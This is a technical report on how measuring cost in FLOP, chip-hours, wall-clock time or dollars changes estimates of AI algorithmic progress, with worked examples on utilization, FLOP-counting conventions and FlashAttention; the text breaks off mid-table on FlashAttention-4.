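# FLOP, wall-clock time or dollars: how the cost unit changes estimates of algorithmic progress in AI

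## What does a measure of algorithmic progress hold fixed, and what are the three units of cost?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, excluding savings from cheaper or faster hardware. To train an AI model, developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does the task well enough. They keep finding ways to reach the same performance at lower cost, such as better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient code. Researchers usually state the pace as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a model of a given quality costs a third as much to train as it did the year before.

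Cost here can mean arithmetic, time or money. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. Most published estimates use FLOP, although Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that people ultimately care about time, energy and expense. The same history can give a different rate of progress in each unit, because a change in engineering or in the market can lower one kind of cost without changing another.

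### What stays fixed

A measure of algorithmic progress needs a fixed performance target. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines performance as a hard metric, such as accuracy or the loss (prediction error) on a test dataset, as distinct from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. In one of its examples, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Only the accuracy target is fixed in that comparison. The 200-fold fall in cost does not isolate algorithmic progress, because the model, the code, the chips and the price of using them could all change.

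One can also fix the budget and measure how much performance rises. Pilz and colleagues call this rise the performance effect. They call the fall in cost at fixed performance the access effect, because more people can then afford a given model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. Fixing performance is more convenient here because it gives a simple ratio of costs.

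Comparing models with similar performance can still give an implausible rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around 5× less training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, doubts that the gap reflects genuine progress. The two models came from different companies, and extrapolating from one month to a year turns an ordinary difference between companies into an absurd rate.

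The same essay uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress", because better training data may account for much of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms. In this report, "algorithmic progress" includes gains from better data unless a study holds the data fixed.

Even a careful definition of efficiency can leave the unit of cost unspecified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it needs less compute, in training or in use, to reach the same performance. The report uses "compute" to cover hardware, software and infrastructure, but its chart of training compute is in FLOP. Readers need a way to convert FLOP into chips or dollars to work out how much of either the more efficient model saves.

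### From operations to hours to dollars

FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Chip makers publish each chip's peak FLOP/s, which depends on the number format and is higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit numbers. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's A100 and 989.4 trillion for its successor, the H100. Both are GPUs, the type of chip most developers use to train large models.

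No real run sustains the peak. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic is the utilization. The usual version is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines in terms of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes:

utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) / peak FLOP/s

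Utilization counts only the arithmetic that training requires, so it excludes calculations that some programs repeat to save memory. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database of models, puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at around 30–50%.

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. A chip delivers its peak FLOP/s times its utilization in each second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so

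chip-hours = FLOP / (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

dollars = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Developers often use the second line to calculate the training costs they publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that full training of the model took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that came to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

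The first line can also be rearranged to estimate FLOP from training time. For models whose developers had not published a FLOP count, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues proposed multiplying training time, number of chips, peak FLOP/s and utilization. Epoch AI's guide applies this method to an image model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. A peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% give 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 13.5 × 10²¹. Some of the FLOP figures behind published rates are therefore conversions from chip time that rely on a guess about utilization.

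### The same identity in growth rates

For rates of progress the levels matter less than the changes. Take logarithms of both lines, combine them, and look at the change from one year to the next. The constant 3,600 drops out, which leaves

g(dollars) = g(FLOP) − g(utilization) − g(peak FLOP/s) + g(price per chip-hour)

where g is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. In terms of factors, the fall in dollar cost equals the fall in FLOP, times the rise in utilization, times the rise in peak speed, times the fall in the price of a chip-hour.

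Peak speed and price together make up hardware price-performance, the peak FLOP/s per dollar. Pilz and colleagues use a simpler two-step model, in which hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Their model has no separate term for utilization, which matters little as long as utilization stays constant.

Their ImageNet figures allow a rough check. They cite a halving of the FLOP needed for 93% accuracy every nine months, or about 40× over four years, and a doubling of hardware price-performance roughly every two years, or 4×. Together these imply a fall in cost of about 160×, while the observed fall was more than 200×. Higher utilization could explain the difference, and so could noise, since both rates are averages over periods much longer than 2017 to 2021.

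Utilization can change. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that three months of software work raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on one type of chip from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. At the higher speed, the same FLOP take 21% fewer chip-hours. Part of the work moved some operations to 8-bit numbers, for which the chip has a higher peak, so not all of the gain can be attributed to utilization. The peak term depends on number format as well as hardware, so a developer can raise the relevant peak on a chip it already owns by changing the format.

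The terms differ in how much more they can grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, stresses that utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from improving it. The FLOP term has no obvious ceiling.

### A worked example

Suppose a training run needs 10²¹ FLOP. That is enough to train a model of 3 billion parameters on about 56 billion tokens, by the common rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The run uses chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100, at 40% utilization, so each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP. The run takes about 694 chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, costs $1,389. The table shows the effect of four changes, each applied separately to this run.

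| Change | FLOP | Chip-hours | Dollars | Units that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²¹ | 694 | $1,389 | |
| Half the FLOP | 5 × 10²⁰ | 347 | $694 | FLOP, chip-hours, dollars |
| Utilization of 50% | 10²¹ | 556 | $1,111 | Chip-hours, dollars |
| Number format with twice the peak, at 30% utilization | 10²¹ | 463 | $926 | Chip-hours, dollars |
| Rent of $1.60 | 10²¹ | 694 | $1,111 | Dollars |

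Better utilization and a lower rental price each bring the bill to $1,111, so nobody could tell from the bill alone whether engineers had improved the code or the provider had cut its price. Changing the format lowers utilization from 40% to 30% but makes the run 1.5 times as fast, because the peak doubles while utilization falls to three quarters of what it was. Utilization is therefore a poor guide to speed when the peak changes too.

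If three of the changes happen in the same year (half the FLOP, the faster format and the lower rent), the run takes 231 chip-hours and costs $370. Progress over that year is 2× in FLOP, 3× in chip-hours and 3.75× in dollars. Over three years at the same rates, these compound to 8×, 27× and about 53×. Only the FLOP figure is independent of hardware and prices by construction. The 3× in chip-hours also counts as algorithmic progress if the chip stays the same. The extra 1.5× is then a non-FLOP gain, meaning a saving on the same hardware that doesn't come from doing less arithmetic. The remaining 1.25× in the dollar figure comes from lower rent.

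Rental prices can also rise. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 according to an index of actual transactions and $3.53 according to the median of advertised rates. At those prices the original run would cost $1,903 or $2,451, with no change to the model, the code or the chip. The prices of similar chips can move in opposite directions. In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of NVIDIA's B200 rose while that of the more expensive B300 fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

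### Wall-clock time and chip-hours

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the end of a run:

wall-clock hours = chip-hours / number of chips

The example run would take 87 hours on 8 chips and 7 hours on 100 with the same algorithm, if utilization stayed at 40%.

In practice utilization tends to fall as the number of chips grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, a set of industry benchmarks, measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, which is wall-clock time at fixed performance. The cloud company CoreWeave entered the same task on three cluster sizes. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) reports times of 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. These runs used 189, 211 and 276 chip-hours. From the smallest cluster to the largest, wall-clock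 time fell by a factor of 2.7 while chip-hours rose by 46%. At a fixed rental price per chip-hour, the bill would also rise by 46%.

A series of record training times can overstate the rate of progress if the number of chips grows between records. In the 2025 results for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, NVIDIA reported a time of 10 minutes, 2.7 times faster than the previous round's best result on the same generation of chips. The new entry used 5,120 GPUs and the old one 2,496, so chip-hours fell by a factor of only about 1.3. The extra chips accounted for more than half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

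The measure must also hold the type of chip fixed. At 40% utilization, the example run would take about 2,226 hours on a single A100 and 702 on a single H100, a roughly threefold speedup due entirely to the hardware. When both the type and the number of chips are fixed, wall-clock time and chip-hours fall by the same proportion, so either can be used to measure algorithmic progress. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fixes both by requiring every entrant to use eight H100s.

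Large training runs seldom meet this condition. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, began pretraining, the long first phase of training, on 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and continued on 1,024 for another 35. Their cost estimate of $2.75 million covers 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, including evaluations and at least a day lost to instability. Epoch AI found that the training time of the models with the most compute grew by 1.53× a year, while the number of chips grew by 1.69× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×. Runs could get longer while algorithms improved because developers used the savings to train better models, so performance was not fixed.

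### Why the unit matters for forecasts

Forecasters use published rates of algorithmic progress to estimate what a given stock of chips will be able to produce. They often do this with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Epoch AI estimates that physical training compute grows by about 4.2× a year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, effective compute grows by about 12.5× a year. If it is 10×, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, effective compute grows by 42×. Because physical compute is measured in FLOP, the algorithmic gain has to be measured in FLOP too, or some hardware gains will be counted twice.

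Converting chips to FLOP requires an assumption about utilization. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of the computing power of leading AI companies, assumes 40%; at 50%, the same chips would yield a quarter more FLOP. Converting FLOP to chips is just as sensitive to such assumptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of 3× a year to infer that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The 3× is a FLOP rate, so the inference holds if utilization, number format and length of the run all stay the same. If utilization had also risen from 30% to 50%, both within the typical range, the model would need fewer than 700 H100s.

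The right rate depends on what is being limited. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3× to 60× a year and concludes that legal thresholds on training compute will have to come down and that dangerous training will become possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A threshold in FLOP has to fall at the FLOP rate, while the size of a sufficient cluster falls at the chip-hour rate, given some limit on how long its owner will wait. In the example year above, the threshold would have to drop by half to keep covering the same run, and the number of chips needed to finish that run by a given date would drop by two thirds.

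## Why do most published estimates count FLOP, and how is the count made?

The practice of measuring AI's algorithmic progress in FLOP began with an OpenAI study of image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much arithmetic it took, year by year, to train a model to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. A model matched AlexNet if its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of ImageNet test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. The FLOP needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 16 months.

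### The AlexNet count

For each model Hernandez and Brown multiplied three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set, here 1.28 million images. The count stops at the epoch in which the model first matches AlexNet. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model of 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Multiplying the 22-fold drop in epochs by the halving of operations per image gives the factor of 44. The table breaks down the count the same way for each model that held the efficiency record.

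| Model | Year | Epochs | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

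Most of the overall gain came from needing fewer passes through the data (epochs). GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many FLOP per image as AlexNet but needed less than a quarter as many FLOP to train to the target, because it needed only 8 epochs. Cutting epochs with an unchanged model also cuts training time in proportion. But a model with fewer FLOP per image may run at lower utilization, so its training time may fall by less than its FLOP count.

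The factor of 44 also depends on choices unrelated to the unit. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the later models' learning-rate schedules, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They also counted only the final training run, which leaves out the compute used to find the design. This omission matters for EfficientNet because its developers used an automated search.

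### Reasons for choosing FLOP

Hernandez and Brown wanted to measure algorithmic improvement alone. They accepted that institutions ultimately care about dollars, but dollar figures also reflect chips, prices and utilization. This applies to the 184-fold fall in cost that they cite from a training contest.

They also reported that their own research was usually limited by FLOP rather than by memory or communication between chips. When FLOP are the limit, a run with half the FLOP takes about half the time, so FLOP are a reasonable proxy for time. But this describes one laboratory's work around 2020 and may not hold for other models or larger clusters.

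A gain measured in FLOP can also easily be multiplied by the growth in physical compute. OpenAI had earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain over those years and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, though they call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

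FLOP is also practical to count, because anyone can work it out from a good description of a model's architecture and training data, even years later and without the original hardware. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information, to avoid guessing at hardware utilization.

Because a FLOP count is independent of hardware, it omits gains from running the same operations faster. Hernandez and Brown note that their 44× leaves out gains from lower precision, higher GPU utilization and better kernels (the small programs that run individual operations on a GPU), and they list these among the reasons it may be too low. As a measure of time saved on the same chips, however, 44× is too low only if the newer models run at least as close to peak speed as AlexNet did.

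### How language-model estimates inherited the unit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the approach over to text. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of a known scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective by a constant percentage every year. Training compute is approximately 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

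The fit's inputs are each model's loss, parameter count (N), amount of training data (D) and publication date, and FLOP enter only through the approximation 6ND. The fit doesn't use training time, hardware or precision, so the estimate doesn't change if engineers train the same model on the same data in half the time. Ho and colleagues nevertheless list software frameworks and FlashAttention, a faster way to run one of a language model's main operations, among algorithmic improvements in their introduction. Such advances can affect their measure only indirectly, for example by making it practical to train on longer passages, which lowers loss. They roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

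Their main estimate also takes D to be the size of the dataset, regardless of how many epochs the model trains for, so a saving like EfficientNet's 22-fold cut in epochs would not be counted. When they replaced dataset size with the number of tokens processed, the median halving time was 3.5 months for models whose number of epochs they knew, and 9.1 months if they assumed a single epoch for the rest.

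The rate that Ho and colleagues found amounts to a gain of about 22,000× when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that total to particular innovations. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the innovation matches the old method's performance with a tenth of the FLOP. They trained small models with and without various innovations, extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023 and accounted for a gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and data.

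Gundlach and colleagues conclude that FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress. They note that FlashAttention reduces time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, that methods of splitting a model across many chips make large runs feasible without making them more FLOP-efficient, and that other changes mainly make training more stable. A FLOP count also leaves out numerical precision, because an operation adds one FLOP whatever its number format.

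### Conventions that change the count

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4. Gundlach and colleagues trained the largest Transformer in their scaling experiments, which had about 29 million parameters, on 40 tokens per parameter, or 1.16 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 2.9 × 10⁷ × 1.16 × 10⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

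**Multiply-adds.** Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Chips do this in a single instruction, and some tools count it as one FLOP. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds. Published figures for AlexNet itself differ for this reason. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of training compute from 2018, gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the numbers in Hernandez and Brown work out at 2.7 × 10¹⁷, mainly because they count a multiply-add once. (Their appendix lists AlexNet at 266.1 teraflop/s-days, but the column is really in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. The figure of 3.1 teraflop/s-days in OpenAI's online summary of the study is correct.)

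The choice doesn't affect the 44× figure, because Hernandez and Brown applied it to every image classifier. It would affect the result if an analyst took an old model's FLOP from one source and a new model's from the other. A factor of 2 equals 16 months of progress at Hernandez and Brown's rate and about 8 months at Ho and colleagues' rate.

The rule of six counts only the arithmetic done with parameters, so it omits attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more FLOP per token as the text gets longer. By Epoch AI's formulas, a standard Transformer layer of width d does about 24d² FLOP per token with its parameters in the forward pass, plus 4Ld to compare the token with L others. Attention therefore adds a fraction L/(6d). For a width of 4,096, that is 8% at a length of 2,048 tokens and 533% at 131,072. Most language models let a token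 attend only to earlier ones, and a count that skips the unused pairs halves these figures. The rule therefore misses little of the computation at short lengths but most of it at long ones, and its count would not reflect a design that reduced the FLOP used for attention.

**Recomputed activations.** To save memory, developers often discard the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The rule of six omits this repeated work, but a tool that records the chip's operations includes it. A developer with enough memory to stop recomputing could therefore cut a run's arithmetic by a quarter without changing the usual count.

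**Sparse models.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times as much. That total is physically impossible, because each GPU would have had to sustain about 5,900 trillion FLOP/s, several times its peak, over the reported 2.788 million GPU hours.

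The count needs a similar correction for word embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. These tables can hold many parameters, but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

### FLOP inferred from chip time

Many papers don't describe a model well enough for anyone to count its operations. Researchers then infer the FLOP from chip time, and any error in the utilization they assume passes straight into the result:

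inferred FLOP = actual FLOP × assumed utilization / actual utilization

Suppose the FLOP needed for some level of performance fall by a factor of 4 while actual utilization rises from 30% to 45%. An analyst who assumes 30% utilization for both models estimates the old model's FLOP correctly but puts the new model's at two thirds of the actual count, and so reports progress of 6×. The extra factor of 1.5 comes from higher utilization, which doesn't reduce the FLOP needed.

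Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% hardware utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks, but the reported values it lists range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's later LaMDA. Using 30% to infer both models' FLOP from chip time would overstate the progress between them by a factor of about 2.3.

OpenAI used both methods where it could in its 2018 analysis. They agreed closely for AlexNet, with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the architecture and about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from GPU time at an assumed utilization of 33%. For an automated search over network designs, the GPU-time estimate was about 40% higher than the direct count, which implies that actual utilization was below 25%. For the speech recognition system DeepSpeech2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilization, while the direct count implies about 60%. OpenAI aimed only to be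 correct within a factor of 2 to 3.

A FLOP count that is off by a factor of two is good enough for estimating progress over long periods. If the true gain since AlexNet were 88× instead of 44×, the yearly rate over seven years would rise only from about 1.7× to 1.9×. In a comparison of two models released a year apart, the same error would double the yearly rate.

Assuming a utilization rate can also make it unclear what an estimate measures. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for ImageNet every nine months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They calculated compute mainly from each model's architecture and data, but where they relied on GPU time, they often assumed 30% utilization. One reason they give for finding faster progress than Hernandez and Brown is that their method captures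 improvements in software libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN. But a faster library shortens training without changing the model's FLOP, so it can lower only the figures inferred from GPU time at an assumed utilization. If most of the figures are direct counts, libraries can explain little of the difference.

An error of this kind probably affects the estimate in Hernandez and Brown that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, to translate English into French equally well. The paper's figure for Seq2Seq, an ensemble of several models, is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, five times the amount OpenAI had inferred for a single model from GPU time at 33% utilization.

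The Transformer figure comes from the paper that introduced the architecture, and the numbers in that paper look high. Hernandez and Brown quote 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the larger of its two Transformers. Epoch AI counts 7.0 × 10¹⁸ from the architecture, and OpenAI's 2018 list gives 7.7 × 10¹⁸ for the same paper. The quoted figure is 3.0 times OpenAI's, the ratio that omitting a utilization of 33% would produce. If the figure for the smaller Transformer has the same flaw, the gain over Seq2Seq was about 180× rather than 61×. Both figures in a second translation estimate, a gain of 9× over a Google system from 2016, come from the Transformer paper, so the flaw would largely cancel there.

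### How far direct counts can diverge

Counting FLOP with software avoids having to guess utilization but introduces other errors. In an experiment published by Epoch AI, Hobbhahn ran 13 image classifiers on one type of NVIDIA GPU and compared several tools for counting their FLOP. Four of the tools agreed closely on the forward pass but did not cover the backward pass. Only a profiler, which records operations as the chip carries them out, covered both.

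The profiler counted a multiply-add as two FLOP, so its totals were twice those of some other tools, but this was easy to correct. It also recorded some operations as zero and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. Hobbhahn could remove the repeated entries but not restore the missing ones. The profiler's FLOP per image also changed with the number of images processed at once, which should make no difference.

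Gundlach and colleagues also measured FLOP with a profiler, though a newer one. They ran it on a single small batch of data and scaled the count up to the whole run. An operation that a profiler misses in both LSTMs and Transformers has little effect on the comparison, but an operation that it misses in only one of them changes the measured gain.

After the corrections, Hobbhahn found utilization between 30% and 75% for most of the classifiers, but under 4% for MobileNet and EfficientNet. Hobbhahn suspected that the profiler had miscounted a type of layer common to both. But utilization was low by every method, including one that tripled another tool's forward-pass FLOP count instead of using the profiler's. The two models may therefore really have been slow for the small amount of arithmetic they do.

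The EfficientNet in this test was EfficientNet-b0, the model behind the 44× gain. If Hernandez and Brown had inferred its FLOP from GPU time, assuming 30% utilization when the actual figure was 4%, they would have overstated its FLOP by a factor of 7.5 and reported a gain of about 6×.

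## How can a model train faster without doing fewer FLOP?

A GPU can finish the same arithmetic sooner if it spends less time waiting. Large training runs fall well short of the GPU's peak speed, partly because a GPU can calculate far faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Programmers have reduced the waiting by rewriting kernels, and the best-known rewritten kernel is faster even though it does more arithmetic than the one it replaced.

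### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A GPU stores most of its data in a large main memory and copies pieces into small, fast memories on the chip to work on them. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) lists the main memory of an A100 as 40–80 GB, with a bandwidth of 1.5–2.0 trillion bytes per second. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast, but each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 KB of it.

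Whether memory or arithmetic limits an operation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it does per byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline rule gives the highest speed it can reach:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two limits are equal when an operation's intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Tan's *FlashAttention & FlashAttention-3* calls this ratio the machine balance. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and, according to ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention*, a bandwidth of about 3 trillion bytes per second, so its balance is about 330 FLOP per byte. Operations with a lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with a higher intensity are compute-bound.

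The table shows the rule applied to two operations on 16-bit numbers. One doubles every number in a 4,096 × 4,096 array, and the other multiplies two matrices of that size.

| | Doubling each number | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 16.8 million | 137 billion |
| Bytes moved | 67 million | 101 million |
| FLOP per byte | 0.25 | 1,365 |
| Attainable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.75 | 989 |
| Shortest possible time (microseconds) | 22 | 139 |

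The matrix product uses each number it loads thousands of times, so arithmetic limits its speed. Doubling uses each number only once, so although it needs 8,192 times fewer FLOP than the matrix product, it still takes about a sixth as long and runs at less than 0.1% of the chip's peak speed. A Transformer has many small operations like this between its matrix products, and they add almost nothing to its FLOP count.

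### Kernel fusion

Suppose a program multiplies every number in the same array by a constant, adds a second constant and then multiplies by a third. If each step has its own kernel, then for each step the GPU reads the array from main memory, does one FLOP per number and writes the array back. The three steps take at least 67 microseconds in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps while the number is on the chip, and writes only the final result. It does the same number of FLOP but cuts memory traffic by two thirds, which reduces the minimum time to 22 microseconds.

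Compilers can fuse many simple operations automatically. Dao and colleagues point out that fusion helps less in training, because the kernel must still write many intermediate results to main memory for the backward pass.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention fuses all of attention into one kernel and avoids storing its largest intermediate results. For every token, attention uses three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value. For a text of N tokens, a standard implementation works in three steps:

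1. Multiply every query by every key, and write the N × N scores to main memory.
2. Read the scores, convert each row into weights that add up to 1 (a function called softmax), and write the weights to main memory.
3. Read the weights and use them to average the values.

Dao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model, using 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads, which are copies of attention that run in parallel. One layer has 1.07 billion scores, which fill 2.1 GB at two bytes per score. The queries, keys and values take only 0.13 GB each, so most of the traffic comes from intermediate results.

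**Tiling.** FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into on-chip memory and goes through the queries block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes a small tile of scores, turns them into weights and adds their contribution to the output, without writing the scores to main memory.

**The running softmax.** Softmax gives a score x the weight eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the whole row, but the kernel sees only part of a row at a time. It therefore keeps two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e raised to each score minus m. When a new block arrives with its own m′ and ℓ′, the kernel combines them:

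m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) × ℓ′

Suppose the first block of a row has scores 2 and 1, so its maximum is m = 2 and its sum is ℓ = 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The next block has a single score of 4, so m′ = 4 and ℓ′ = 1. The combined maximum is 4 and the combined sum is e⁻² × 1.368 + 1 = 1.185, the same as if all three scores were processed at once. The kernel rescales its partial output by the same factors, so the final result is exact apart from rounding.

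The backward pass uses the attention weights again. Instead of storing them, FlashAttention saves only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, then recomputes the scores tile by tile from the queries and keys during the backward pass. Standard attention takes six large matrix products, two forward and four backward, and recomputation adds a seventh. Recomputing results to save memory usually slows training, but here it is faster because the GPU can redo the arithmetic in less time than it would take to fetch the stored results.

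Dao and colleagues report these totals for the forward and backward passes on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 times less |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times less |

The absolute FLOP counts look about twelve times too low. With the stated settings, six matrix products take 825 billion FLOP and seven take 962 billion, which would make the increase 17% instead of 13%.

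Counted in operations the chip carries out, FlashAttention would slightly reduce efficiency, to 0.89 times its former level. The rule of six would show no change, because it omits both attention and recomputation. Measured in chip-hours, FlashAttention is a 5.7× gain on this part of the model.

Developers can also use the saved time to improve a model's performance. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on passages of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while training with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software took 4.7 days on passages of 1,024. The longer passages required more attention arithmetic per token, but they lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 17.5.

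### Later versions and newer chips

Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can move asymptotically less data than theirs for every size of on-chip memory. Later versions have gained speed mainly by keeping more parts of the chip busy at once. FlashAttention-2 (2023) divided long texts among more of the chip's processing units. FlashAttention-3 (2024) used the H100's ability to move data and calculate at the same time. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used framework for training models, reported that FlashAttention-3 ran 1.5–2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 and reached 740 trillion FLOP/s, 75% of the H100's peak.

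FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, NVIDIA's next generation of chip. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the kernel for the B200 in *FlashAttention-4*. The chip's peak for 16-bit matrix products is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice the H100's, but its on-chip memory and the units that compute exponentials for softmax are no faster per clock cycle. The paper extends the roofline to these parts by calculating how many clock cycles each needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128.

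| Clock cycles per tile | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| On-chip memory traffic | 768 | 3,328 |

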